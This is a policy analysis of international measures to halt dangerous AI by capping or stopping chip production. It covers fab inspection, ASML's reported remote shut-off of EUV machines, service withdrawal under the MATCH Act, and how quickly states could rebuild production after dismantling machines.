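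Three of the same researchers had proposed a production ban earlier that year. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) outline a "Chip Production Moratorium", which amounts to a cap of zero. They argue that the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet, and cite forecasts that AI computing power will grow tenfold within two years and a hundredfold by 2030. They say rules for existing chips and limits on research would help but might not be needed to delay dangerous AI by decades. The November draft relies on both. The earlier view was more optimistic about fab measures, and each year of production makes it harder to defend. Barnett and colleagues say the plan's effectiveness depends on how soon it starts.

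Production caps are more prominent in the "Compute Pause Button", a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues for blocking dangerous training runs. Governments would agree on quotas, possibly through a "Chip Producers Alliance", and divide them among their manufacturers. Chipmakers would need a licence to produce above a set threshold. Those that exceeded their quota or falsified data could be fined, lose their licence, or lose access to lithography machines and design software. Governments could raise or lower the quotas as risks, demand and stockpiles changed.

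The plan borrows from several other schemes, none of which fits closely. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production quotas for controlled substances based on expected legitimate use, but it acts under the law of a single country. OPEC coordinates oil production between states, but its members have often exceeded their quotas. Cutting the supply of chips may raise their price, as it does with oil, so manufacturers might lose much less revenue than output while buyers are queuing for AI chips. Under the US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, the government paid farmers to grow less, and similar payments could compensate chipmakers.

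### Checking a cap

Inspectors can begin by estimating the most a fab could produce. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests using the fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines. At 220 wafers an hour, ASML's standard EUV machine makes about 158,000 exposures in a month of nonstop operation. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures (an assumed figure), ten machines can finish at most 79,000 wafers a month. At the yields in the earlier example, that is enough for about 1.7 million two-die AI chips. Inspectors can use this calculation to estimate a state's capacity, but not to tell whether a fab that mostly makes phone chips is keeping to an AI quota.

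To enforce a cap on advanced chips, inspectors have to know what is on the wafers. A wafer of AI processors carries 60 or 70 very large dies, while a wafer of phone processors carries several hundred small ones, so telling them apart should be easy. Wasil and colleagues propose examining a sample of chips, possibly partway through production. Inspectors could also check the masks, because each chip design needs its own set, and Al Ramiah and colleagues include EUV masks among the components they would register. They would also require chipmakers to record every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger, which national regulators and international inspectors would compare with the factory's output and shipping records.

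Wafer counts alone are not precise enough for a quota on chips. In the example with 48,000 wafers, a yield error of five percentage points would amount to 144,000 dies, enough for 72,000 AI chips. Inspectors would therefore need to count working dies after testing and account for the rejects. The MIRI draft has a similar rule for finished chips, under which a broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

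Power and material use are weaker evidence. Barnett and colleagues note that electricity monitoring and satellite images can confirm that a fab has shut down. These methods are much less useful for a fab that stays open, because it uses power whether it makes AI chips or phone chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues would track process gases, photoresists and other supplies, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are unsure whether raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking.

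Some checking is possible without access to the fab. Epoch AI already estimates output from companies' published figures, but such estimates are rough. Inspectors might be able to use them to detect a country producing twice its quota, but would miss an excess of 10 percent.

Resident inspectors could do much better, and would need to cover only a few sites. Scher and colleagues say that most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably runs in only two or three plants, although the move to 3 nm will add others. They cite as a precedent the 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. It allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile factories. Inspectors at the gates could weigh departing vehicles and sometimes X-ray them, but could not enter the factories. AI chips are harder to check this way because inspectors can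 tell little about what a chip can do from how it looks.

Inspectors would therefore probably have to work inside the fab, where they could also learn the manufacturer's process secrets, so chipmakers would have strong reason to resist. One compromise would be to let inspectors examine wafers as they enter and leave the production line without seeing the steps in between. Countries already accept continuous inspection of some private businesses. Scher and colleagues note, for example, that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

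After a wafer leaves the fab, inspectors depend on the chain of custody, a record of who holds each chip and where. They could compare the working dies leaving the fab with the dies and HBM arriving at the packaging plant, then compare finished packages with the chips in data centres. A million B300s, for instance, should contain 288 million gigabytes of HBM. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose giving each chip a cryptographic identifier at manufacture, which would be safer than a printed serial number.

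Recent experience with export controls shows how such checks can fail. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends that inspectors compare the chips at a site with the number and serial numbers the company has reported, but notes that this works only if the inspectors have a reliable record of what should be there. They also need to know who is showing them around. In a 2026 smuggling case involving three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

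### How feasible the checks are

Two sets of researchers have rated these checks, with Scher a member of both.

| Measure | Scher and Thiergart (2024) | Barnett and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting and monitoring fabs | High, under 1 year | Medium |
| Tracking or controlling equipment and materials | Medium, 1–3 years | Medium |
| Detecting new or unregistered fabs | High, under 1 year | High |
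| Verifying that a fab has shut down | not rated | High |

The ratings for fab inspections differ mainly because the papers use different scales. Scher and Thiergart give "High" to anything without a major technological hurdle, even if implementing it would take thousands of people. Their time estimates cover both design and implementation, but assume political will comparable to the US response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings. Barnett and colleagues use "Medium" for measures that need significant real-world effort, which seems a fairer description of placing foreign inspectors in TSMC's fabs. Their higher rating for a verified shutdown supports the case for a complete ban, since an idle fab is easier to check than one with a quota.

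Koopmanschap and Barten also think production control is technically sufficient today, because they believe no one could secretly build a fab that could make frontier AI chips. They expect the control to become less secure if dangerous AI needs much less computing power in the future, since a smaller and simpler fab might then be enough. Their assessment leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which are probably the larger obstacles.

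Their comparison of eight proposals lists three that include fab inspections, and neither of the two that would cap production is among them. This slightly understates the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which does describe factory audits. But Scher and colleagues' draft agreement leaves its monitoring methods to an annex, so the details of how to verify a cap remain largely unwritten.

### How fast a state could reverse a cap

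A state that leaves an agreement that caps chip output still has working fabs. The engineers know the process, the machines are qualified, and the lines may never have stopped making AI chips. The state only has to start more AI wafers. The first additional chips would be ready about six months later, and installing them would take another one or two quarters. A cap by itself therefore delays new computing power by roughly nine months to a year after the state leaves.

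Reaching a much larger stock would take longer. Suppose the world were a single state that had capped its stock at 50 million H100e, then decided to double it and could return to producing 33 million a year. If a fifth of the stock retired annually, it would have 73 million after one year of full production, 91 million after two and 106 million after three. Including the initial six months, it would reach 100 million about three years after its decision, not counting installation time. If it could produce 66 million a year, it would need less than a year and a half.

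The faster schedule is possible because a cap on AI chips doesn't remove the capacity to make phone processors. Scher and colleagues intend their annual limit to prevent excess production capacity, and it would discourage companies from building more. But the state could still switch existing wafer production from phone processors to AI chips. Supplies of HBM and packaging would then determine how quickly output grew. If manufacturers had converted their HBM and packaging lines to other products during the agreement, as they probably would under a cap of zero, the state would also have to convert them back.

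If an agreement capped only finished chips, a state could lawfully stockpile tested processor dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), then package them within about two months of withdrawing. The agreement would need to limit those stockpiles too.

Resident inspectors would notice the extra AI wafers within days, and expelling the inspectors would be just as clear a warning. The first extra chips would take six months to produce, so other governments would have most of that time to respond.

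## Switching machines off remotely and withdrawing service

A state bound only by an output cap could break it quickly because its EUV machines would still be running. An agreement could instead require the machines to be stopped. ASML can reportedly switch them off remotely, and it could also withdraw the spare parts, software updates and engineers that keep them working. Both methods look attractive for halting production because governments would need only one company's cooperation and no one would have to enter a fab. But ASML has said very little about either method in public, and journalists and campaigners have often claimed more than the evidence supports.

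### What Bloomberg reported in 2024

The claim that ASML can disable its machines remotely comes from a single Bloomberg story of May 2024, which TechCentral republished. Its sources were unnamed. Two said US officials had told their Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts that they worried about what would happen if China attacked Taiwan. Two others said the Dutch government had met ASML about the threat, and that ASML had reassured officials that it could disable the machines remotely. The Dutch government had also simulated an invasion to assess the risks.

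Bloomberg's sources said that ASML can force a shut-off as part of the regular servicing and updates that EUV machines need, but gave few other details. The Register's *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024) takes this to mean a software update applied during maintenance, and adds that it isn't clear how ASML could disable equipment in a Taiwanese factory. The method matters for an agreement because a command that ASML can send at any moment would stop a fab the same day, while one that has to wait for the next update might take weeks. Bloomberg also wrote that TSMC can disable the machines itself, but did not describe how.

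ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and the White House National Security Council and the US defence and commerce departments did not respond. ASML declined again when The Register and TNW (2024) asked, though it confirmed to The Register that its equipment needs a lot of maintenance. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had already told CNN that a military invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable". He may have meant a shut-off, but a fab that lost its foreign suppliers would also stop working. Neither ASML nor any government appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the ability since.

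An assurance described by two unnamed people is fairly thin evidence, especially as several parties had reasons to want the story believed. ASML depends on the Dutch government for its export licences. Governments that hope to deter an invasion benefit if China's leaders expect to capture useless factories. The story could still be true. A company that updates and services software-controlled machines could plausibly also stop one, but no one has publicly demonstrated this.

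Many retellings dropped the caveats or changed the facts. Data Center Dynamics' *ASML adds remote kill switch to TSMC's EUV machines* says ASML installed a switch and ran the invasion simulations itself. heise online's *In case China invades Taiwan* says ASML reassured the US government, and Techzine's *ASML chip machines can be remotely disabled* limits the claim to the High-NA model, although Bloomberg described the whole EUV line. *Building the Pause Button*, by volunteers at the campaign group PauseAI, goes further, treating the remote switches as established and concluding that "in some important ways, the Pause button is already built". An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *ASML Can Remotely Disable EUV Lithography to Cripple TSMC* (2024), also states the ability as fact in its title.

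Bloomberg's sources described a shut-off, which need not damage anything, although some popular versions say the machines self-destruct. This is the most important correction for estimating rebuild time, because a state might restart a stopped machine within weeks but could wait years to replace a destroyed one.

### The dispute over a missing machine

In 2026, the US government suspected that an EUV machine had reached China. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, asked ASML's leadership about it in a series of meetings. According to Jacobs, unnamed senior officials told Bloomberg that ASML had shipped EUV-related transport equipment and components to Chinese customers, but they provided no records and did not claim to have proof of a working machine. ASML denied shipping either a machine or any EUV-specific equipment. Verdict reported that the US Commerce Department had not commented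 on whether it had evidence.

After Lutnick's April meeting, ASML circulated a document in Washington titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China". It lists 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 that have been decommissioned, none of them in China. In the document, ASML also claims that it automatically detects "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" across the fleet, and that customers cannot move a machine without its help. The second claim is easy to accept, since each machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs specialised handling.

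If ASML's account is right, the company knows where all 340 EUV machines are and would notice if one stopped sending signals or behaved oddly. That is much of the information inspectors would need to check that the machines had stopped. With access to the same signals, inspectors could compare ASML's list with the machines they find in fabs. Knowing how many wafers each machine exposes would also help them check a production cap, but public sources don't establish whether ASML can count the wafers. The company says it cannot access its customers' proprietary data, though those data might not include ordinary operating records.

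ASML made these claims about itself while trying to avoid tighter restrictions on its sales, and no independent body has published a check of them. An alarm that a machine has lost its connection would also not show why this happened or what the machine did next. US officials remained sceptical after ASML made its case.

The dispute adds almost nothing to the evidence that ASML can disable machines remotely. A machine can send data to ASML without accepting a stop command, and none of the passages that Jacobs quotes mentions one. Such a command would have been useful to mention to officials who feared that a machine was in the wrong hands. But ASML may have kept quiet because customers would dislike hearing that their supplier can shut down their factories, so its silence is weak evidence either way.

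### Commands, permissions and service

People often use "kill switch" to mean several things. ASML might send a command that stops the machine, software might stop working when a permission expires, or ASML might withhold updates. ASML might also stop sending parts and engineers without disabling the machine itself. The table compares these measures and marks inferences.

| | Stop command | Expiring permission | End of parts and engineers |
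|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | ASML, reportedly; TSMC may have its own means | Whoever renews the permission | ASML, within the limits of export licences |
| How fast it works | Within a day or at the next update; unsettled | By the end of the current permission | Gradually, over months or years |
| How to reverse it | ASML lifts the stop and engineers check the machine (inferred) | The issuer renews it and engineers check the machine (inferred) | ASML returns and repairs what has failed |
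| How long the machine runs | Not at all after the command | Until the permission expires | No public figure for EUV |
| Public evidence that it exists | Unnamed sources | None for EUV machines | Well established |

ASML may be technically able to stop a machine but lack the legal right to do so. Chipmakers own their machines and could cite their contracts. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, but no public source establishes whether it could order the company to stop a machine that a customer owns in another country. An agreement would have to give ASML the authority to stop machines, probably through new laws in both the Netherlands and the countries with the fabs, and settle who compensates the chipmakers.

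It is also unknown how quickly a stopped machine could restart. Even if the stop did no damage, engineers would have to check the machine's vacuum, light source and optics, then print test wafers to confirm that it prints accurately. This would probably take days or weeks after a short stop. If the machine had been idle for years, the problems would depend on how well it had been maintained.

Expiring permissions are mostly a future possibility. Withholding an update usually doesn't stop a machine, because it can keep running on its old software. The software would have to check for a valid permission and block operation without one. An agreement could require this, for example with permissions that last 30 days. Production would then continue only while the responsible body kept renewing them, so a deadlock in that body would stop the machines within a month. But an administrative failure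 would also stop them, and an unplanned stop of the world's leading-edge fabs would be extremely expensive.

### How long machines last without ASML

Everyone involved agrees that EUV machines depend on ASML's service, but estimates of how long they would last without it are vague. In the Bangkok Post's copy of the Bloomberg story, the unnamed sources say the machines "quickly stop working" without ASML's spare parts, but give no number of days or months.

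Most of the other estimates are for DUV machines in China. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) claims that Chinese fabs would face falling yields within 12 to 18 months of losing ASML's maintenance, but gives no source. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, says that an end to servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. The two claims may be compatible, because a machine can keep making chips while its yields fall. EUV machines probably need more upkeep than DUV machines, because they vaporise tin droplets tens of thousands of times a second close to a very delicate mirror. This suggests that they would deteriorate sooner without servicing, but no one has published a figure.

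Spending on service gives a rough idea of how much servicing DUV machines need. ASML's yearly service revenue in China is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). If all of that were for the about 350 immersion scanners there, it would be roughly $3 million to $4 million per machine. The true figure is lower because ASML also services other machines.

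A simple model shows how much the missing number matters. Suppose that each month a share f of the working machines breaks down in a way that only ASML could repair. After m months, the share still working is:

working share = (1 − f)^m

If f is 2 percent, 78 percent of the machines still work after a year, and half have failed after almost three years. If f is 10 percent, only 28 percent still work after a year, and half have failed after about seven months. Both rates are invented, but they roughly match "a few years" and "quickly". The model leaves out machines that slow down or lose precision before they fail.

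If ASML withdrew service, many chipmakers could still do some upkeep themselves. Some, reportedly including TSMC, have joint service contracts under which their own engineers do part of the routine maintenance. They also hold some spare parts, so they could presumably keep their machines running longer than a fab that relied on ASML for everything.

Repairs would take longer the more machines had failed. If 2 percent of the working machines failed each month, about 120 of the 314 EUV machines would be out of order after two years, and ASML would need a year to repair them at a rate of ten a month. If 10 percent failed each month, about 290 would be out of order, and repairs would take nearly two and a half years. ASML might repair far more or far fewer than ten a month, depending on how many of its service engineers and suppliers remained. Ending service could therefore add substantially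 to rebuild time, but negotiators would have trouble predicting by how much.

### The MATCH Act

The US Congress is considering the MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, which would press the Netherlands, Japan and other US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and the servicing of machines already there. The bill mainly concerns DUV machines, because ASML has never had permission to sell EUV machines to China. It is the closest existing case to a treaty that ends service, although the countries whose fabs it affects have not agreed to it.

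The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the version before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April, defines service very broadly. This includes installation, calibration, repair, diagnosis, training, troubleshooting, and software or firmware updates, whether done in person or remotely. Under this definition, an engineer in the Netherlands who helped a Chinese fab by video call would need a licence.

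The strictness of the proposed licensing has changed since April. The US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), as introduced, would require officials to deny licences for servicing machines at the Chinese fabs it covers. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. If they failed, the US would apply its own rules to their companies. It could claim authority over foreign machines containing any controlled US content, which could include ASML's.

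The House committee's text also requires a licence for servicing but drops the instruction to deny it. It gives allies 240 days, with a possible 60 more, and the law would expire after five years. However, an ambiguous reporting clause would have officials certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", immediately after a clause that presumes denial for exports. An administration that wanted to refuse every servicing licence could probably cite those words.

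Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece against the Act, gives the committee vote as 36 to 8. Congressional leaders then agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for the last half century. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval they needed had agreed. According to Eastland's sources, negotiators had softened the ban on servicing restricted machines, so ASML could service them with US permission. Congress had not yet released the final text or passed the defence bill. Some of the loudest criticism targets the full ban in earlier versions.

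The bill's sponsors regard continued service as a loophole. China can no longer buy certain advanced machines, but ASML may still help maintain the ones already sold there. Chinese chipmakers have also been stockpiling machines. IO+ reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on sales alone would take time to limit their production. The bill exempts existing fabs in China that belong to companies based elsewhere. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, describes this as an exception for US- or allied-controlled plants.

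ASML's main objection is that the act would push China to develop competing technology faster, as its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, but takes the remark from Reuters. ASML also has a lot of money at stake, since it expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China. IO+ quotes Dassen as saying that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent. That is several times the service revenue usually cited for China, so the figure probably includes lost machine sales.

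The Dutch government calls the bill's reach into other countries "unacceptable" and wants to decide on licences case by case. After a meeting of EU trade ministers, the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should coordinate export controls rather than have them imposed, according to tv3.lt's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*. China has condemned the bill as "technological terrorism". Under decrees it issued in 2026, a foreign company that drops a contract because of another country's sanctions risks severe punishment, according to IO+. ASML could therefore break Chinese law by obeying American law. A treaty that China had signed would avoid this conflict, because both governments would give the company the same instruction.

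### Whether abandoned machines would be copied

*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, November 2026) makes the most detailed case against ending service. Its author is a lithography engineer who writes under a pseudonym and claims 30 years in the field. If ASML had to stop servicing the 350 or so immersion scanners in China, worth more than $25 billion, the engineer expects that the fabs would turn to a Chinese toolmaker, Shanghai Aishengna, for maintenance, and that it could then take the machines apart and copy them piece by piece.

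The essay gives even more weight to data. The scanners produce operating data that the fabs cannot see and that ASML uses to improve its designs. A Chinese company that took over the service would gain access to this data and learn how the machines behave over years of production, as well as how they are built. It could also hire ASML's local staff, according to the summary of the argument in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. @lithos_graphein argues that continued exports, by contrast, keep Chinese toolmakers out of the market. Even Nikon cannot get its immersion scanners into advanced fabs, although the engineer considers them as good as ASML's.

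Supporters of the bill think China will copy the machines anyway. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told the Dutch newspaper FD that China will inevitably use them to build its own industry and push ASML out of the market. China already has the hardware, including stockpiled machines that a toolmaker could study without interrupting production. On this view, ASML's help mainly lets Chinese fabs make more AI chips in the meantime.

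@lithos_graphein's own account of China's failures also weakens the argument about copying parts. The engineer writes that Chinese attempts at advanced lithography have failed for nearly two decades because the field has no shortcuts. If so, taking the machines apart might not help much. The argument about data and staff is harder to dismiss, because Chinese companies would gain something they don't already have.

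The two sides agree that Chinese fabs would struggle without ASML, but disagree about whether Chinese engineers could learn to maintain the machines before too many failed. If the machines last only a year without ASML's service, China would lose a great deal of production before its engineers learned much. If they last five years, a local service company would have time to become competent, and perhaps to start building its own machines. No one has published the failure data that would settle this. The softer licensing rule makes a complete cutoff, which would test the question, less likely, since US officials could allow enough service for ASML to keep control of its staff and data.

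The same concern applies to EUV machines under an agreed halt. If ASML stopped servicing them while fabs kept them running, chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would have a strong incentive to learn to maintain the machines themselves. That knowledge would help any state that later left the agreement rebuild faster. If the goal is to stop production, it would be better to switch the machines off and have ASML keep maintaining them under inspection, or to store or dismantle them.

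### A remote stop as part of an agreement

A working stop command would be the fastest measure against new chip production. States could use it as soon as an agreement came into force, without first hiring inspectors or taking machines apart. Fabs would still turn out AI chips for some months, because EUV mainly prints the transistors and the finest wiring, which come early in the process. They could use DUV machines to complete many of the wafers already past those steps.

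The measure is also broad. Each machine stopped would lower a fab's capacity by roughly 7,900 wafers a month, on the earlier assumption of 20 exposures per wafer. The company could still give the remaining capacity to AI processors, as it could under a general wafer cap. Stopping all the machines would prevent this, but it would also end leading-edge production for everyone.

A remote stop is weak because it adds little to rebuild time. If all production stopped at the end of 2026 and the states abandoned the agreement two years later, the world's stock of AI chips would by then have fallen from 50 million H100e to 32 million, at the earlier retirement rate of a fifth a year. If ASML restarted the machines at once, the first new AI chips would be ready in about six months, when the stock would be about 29 million. At 33 million new H100e a year, the stock would pass 50 million again around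 nine months later. Recovery would take about 15 months in all, plus the time to restart the machines and install the chips. By comparison, the state that lost its fab building in the earlier example needed five years to regain its original stock.

This assumes that ASML cooperates. If it refused to lift the stop, a state with EUV machines in its fabs might have to make chips without them or develop a replacement, which would take far longer. The same shut-off could delay one state by a few weeks and another by many years, depending on their relations with the Netherlands and with the governments that can put pressure on it. According to Amuse on X, the US has successfully pressured the Netherlands before. When the US had no legal power to block ASML's first EUV sale to China, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, and the export licence lapsed.

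China would have good reason to distrust such an arrangement. The governments involved are the US and its allies, and the machines and the company are on their territory, so Washington might easily get production restarted. None of ASML's EUV machines is known to be in China, and Bloomberg's report does not cover the DUV machines that Chinese fabs use. ASML would presumably also have no control over the prototype EUV machine that Chinese researchers had developed by December 2025, according to a Reuters report that Verdict cites. An agreement would therefore need a separate way to stop Chinese production. This one-sided control also affects each side's willingness to sign an agreement and stay in it.

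An agreement could reduce some of the distrust by requiring both American and Chinese approval before ASML restarted a machine, and by placing inspectors in the fabs to confirm that it stayed off. Both governments would first need to see the stop command work. ASML could demonstrate it on a few machines of each model and measure how long they take to return to production. Without such a test, an agreement that relied on remote disabling would depend on what unnamed sources told Bloomberg in 2024.

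## Idling, storing and dismantling EUV machines

A machine that ASML has stopped remotely remains in its fab, complete and connected, and can run again once ASML lifts the stop. States that want a restart to take longer would have to act on the machines themselves. From least to most severe, they could stop deliveries of new machines, seal existing ones in place, move them to guarded storage, remove essential parts, or destroy them.

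AI chips need only a small part of the world's EUV capacity, so a few remaining machines could undo much of the effect of idling, storing or dismantling the rest. How fast machines return depends more on whether ASML and ZEISS can still build new ones than on what happens to the old ones.

### From a delivery freeze to destruction

ASML reports how many machines it ships and how long it takes to build one. Its 2026 results do not include the time needed to install a machine, or to restart one after years of standing idle, so most of the times in the table are rough estimates. The last row adds ASML's building time of 15 to 22 weeks to the 12 months allowed for installation and qualification in the earlier rebuilding example.

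| Step | What a restart requires | Time until a machine prints good wafers |
|---|---|---|
| No new deliveries | Nothing, because existing machines keep running | None |
| Idling under seal | Removing the seals, starting the light source, printing test wafers | Days or weeks after a short stop; unknown after many years |
| Guarded storage | Transport, reassembly, alignment, qualification | Perhaps 6 to 12 months |
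| Key modules removed and stored | Refitting, alignment, qualification | Perhaps several months |
| Key modules destroyed | New modules, refitting, alignment, qualification | Perhaps a year, if their makers are still working |
| Whole machine destroyed | A new machine, installation, qualification | About a year and a half, if ASML and its suppliers are still working |

A delivery freeze only stops the fleet from growing. ASML (2026) plans to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and is looking into a further 30 percent rise for 2028. Yearly output would then grow from about 65 standard machines in 2026 to about 85 in 2027 and about 110 in 2028. In mid-2026, 314 machines were in use. If half of that year's machines arrived after that point, the world would have about 345 at the end of 2026 and 540 two years later. If deliveries were frozen at the end of 2026, it would still have about 345 two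 years later. AI companies could probably keep expanding for years by outbidding other buyers, as they could under a general wafer cap.

A freeze also needs a rule for unfinished machines. *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026) defines ASML's cycle time as the time from the start of production in its clean rooms to shipping. At 65 machines a year and a cycle time of 22 weeks, ASML has about 27 under construction at any moment (65 × 22 / 52). These would be the quickest new machines to obtain for a state that left the agreement.

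Upgrades need a rule too. In ASML's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief financial officer Roger Dassen says the current model processes 230 wafers an hour and one due in 2027 will process 260. He also says service and upgrade sales beat the company's forecast by €400 million in one quarter, mainly because chipmakers wanted more output from machines they already had.

Idling goes further, because staff would shut down the light source and inspectors would seal the controls and the opening through which wafers enter. The machine would stay in the clean room, probably with its pumps and cooling running to protect the mirrors and stages. If ASML's engineers kept maintaining it, a restart after a year or two might take only weeks. But Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, and spare parts and experienced engineers would become scarce over that time. ASML shipped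 its first EUV machine for high-volume manufacturing in 2018, so nobody has restarted one after ten idle years.

For guarded storage, ASML's specialists would take each machine apart, pack it and move it. Lithography machines can withstand this. ASML sold 17 used ones in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports another eight in the third quarter, though neither source shows whether any were EUV machines. Before a stored machine can print again, it has to be transported, reassembled and aligned, and the fab has to keep or prepare a suitable space for it.

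Where the machines are stored matters more than how they are packed. A government that leaves the agreement can take back machines from a warehouse on its own territory, so storage delays it by perhaps a year. If the warehouse is in another country, the government has to persuade that country to release the machines, and if it fails, it is no better off than if they had been scrapped. Taiwan and South Korea would presumably resist sending their most valuable equipment abroad for this reason.

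### Taking out the optics

An agreement could leave most of each machine in the fab and remove only one module. The main candidates are the light source, the stages that move the wafer and the mask, and the optics. The best choice is a module that takes a long time to replace and is easy to store and count.

By these standards the projection optics are the strongest candidate, since only ZEISS makes them. They are also fairly small. Tom's Hardware reports that High-NA projection optics weigh about 12 tonnes, roughly seven times as much as the standard ones, so a standard set weighs about 1.7 tonnes. The sets from 314 machines would together weigh around 540 tonnes, as much as three complete EUV machines, and could all be stored in one well-guarded building.

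The light source looks weaker. Its collector mirror sits next to the tin plasma and wears out, so ASML presumably keeps replacements in stock. No public source gives how long it takes to build a new laser or stage, but neither depends on ZEISS's mirror-making.

By destroying only the optics, states would get much of the delay of destroying whole machines at a lower cost, because ZEISS would have to make a new set for each machine either way. The two delays would be closest if ZEISS is a slower manufacturer than ASML, but the evidence on that conflicts. In its annual report for 2025, ASML said that ZEISS's capacity limited its output. But in October 2026 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors that its supply chain, including ZEISS, was not the limiting factor, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). ZEISS may have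 caught up in the meantime, in which case it could replace destroyed optics somewhat faster than ASML could replace whole machines.

Destroying whole machines would be expensive. A new one cost about €240 million in the third quarter of 2026, so replacing 314 would cost about €75 billion. Many of the 314 are older and worth less, but chipmakers would still expect compensation on that scale.

The machines' parts also have to be destroyed. ASML reuses 90 percent of the parts that come back from customers and its own factory, so parts from a retired machine can be used as spares. Jacobs does not report what happened to the 26 decommissioned EUV machines on the company's list. The parties to an agreement would have to find out, since even one complete machine among the 26 would matter.

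### Replacing the whole fleet

At its 2026 rate of 65 machines a year, ASML would need nearly five years to replace every machine in use (314 / 65 ≈ 4.8). It would need 3.7 years at the 85 machines a year planned for 2027, and 2.9 years at 110. If it built 85 in the first year and 110 in each later year, as planned, it would need just over three years. The plan looks realistic, because ASML (2026) said on its July call with investors that the increases would need no new clean rooms. Khaleej Times reports that the company is considering perhaps a dozen more machines a year by 2028, but its new site near Eindhoven will not open before 2029.

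Chipmakers would need fewer new machines than they had lost, because the new ones are faster. The model before the current one exposed 160 wafers an hour. If that was the average for the lost fleet, which is only a guess, 218 new machines exposing 230 wafers an hour would restore the lost capacity. ASML could build them in a little over two years on its current plan.

These figures are for the return of the whole leading-edge industry, including chips for phones and PCs. A state that wanted only AI chips could start making them much sooner.

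### What one machine can make

In the earlier example, a million AI chips with two large processor dies each took about 48,000 wafers. At an assumed 20 EUV exposures per wafer, they need:

48,000 × 20 = 960,000 exposures

An EUV machine that exposed 2,500 wafers a day could print the critical layers of a million AI processors in 384 days.

The daily figure is cautious. Running nonstop at its rated 230 wafers an hour, the current model would expose 5,520 a day and finish in 174 days. But machines stop for maintenance and lose time to mask changes. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML's High-NA machines are available almost 90 percent of the time. If standard machines do equally well, one could expose about 5,000 wafers a day and finish in a little over six months.

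The number of wafers is also uncertain. Published die counts and yields gave a range of 33,000 to 56,000. At 2,500 to 5,000 exposures a day, one machine would take between four and fifteen months to expose them. This assumes 20 exposures per wafer, but the actual number depends on the process, and chipmakers seldom publish it. At 40 exposures per wafer, the time would double.

High-bandwidth memory adds to the total. The 288 gigabytes in a B300 take 96 memory dies of 3 gigabytes. Suppose a memory wafer gives 300 good dies and needs three EUV exposures. A million chips then require:

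96,000,000 / 300 = 320,000 memory wafers
320,000 × 3 = 960,000 exposures

With these inputs, the memory and the processors happen to need the same number of exposures, 960,000 each. The total is 1.92 million, or about 1.9 per finished AI chip. The memory figure is less certain because ASML told investors that newer generations of memory use more EUV layers but gave no count. The memory would need 320,000 exposures at one per wafer and 1.9 million at six. Older generations used few EUV layers or none, so a chipmaker short of EUV machines could make older memory and save the machines for processors.

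The general formula is:

AI chips per year = machines × exposures per machine per year / exposures per chip

The table applies it to the machines that might remain after a partial dismantling, at 2,500 to 5,000 exposures a day, assuming all of them are used for AI chips. A B300 counts as 2.3 H100e, based on Nvidia's rated 8-bit speed.

| Machines left | Share of the 314 | AI chips per year | H100e per year |
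|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.5–1 million | 1–2 million |
| 3 | 1% | 1.4–2.9 million | 3–7 million |
| 16 | 5% | 8–15 million | 17–35 million |
| 31 | 10% | 15–29 million | 34–68 million |

The world produced an estimated 33 million H100e of AI chips in 2026. By this calculation, printing them would take only 15 to 30 machines, so states could dismantle nine-tenths of the fleet without lowering AI chip output. The remaining tenth roughly matches the 10 to 12 percent of leading-edge wafers that went to the largest AI chip designers in 2025. To stop the installed stock of AI chips from growing, yearly output would have to fall to about 10 million H100e. Five to nine machines could print that many, so states relying on dismantling alone would have to remove 97 or 98 percent of the fleet.

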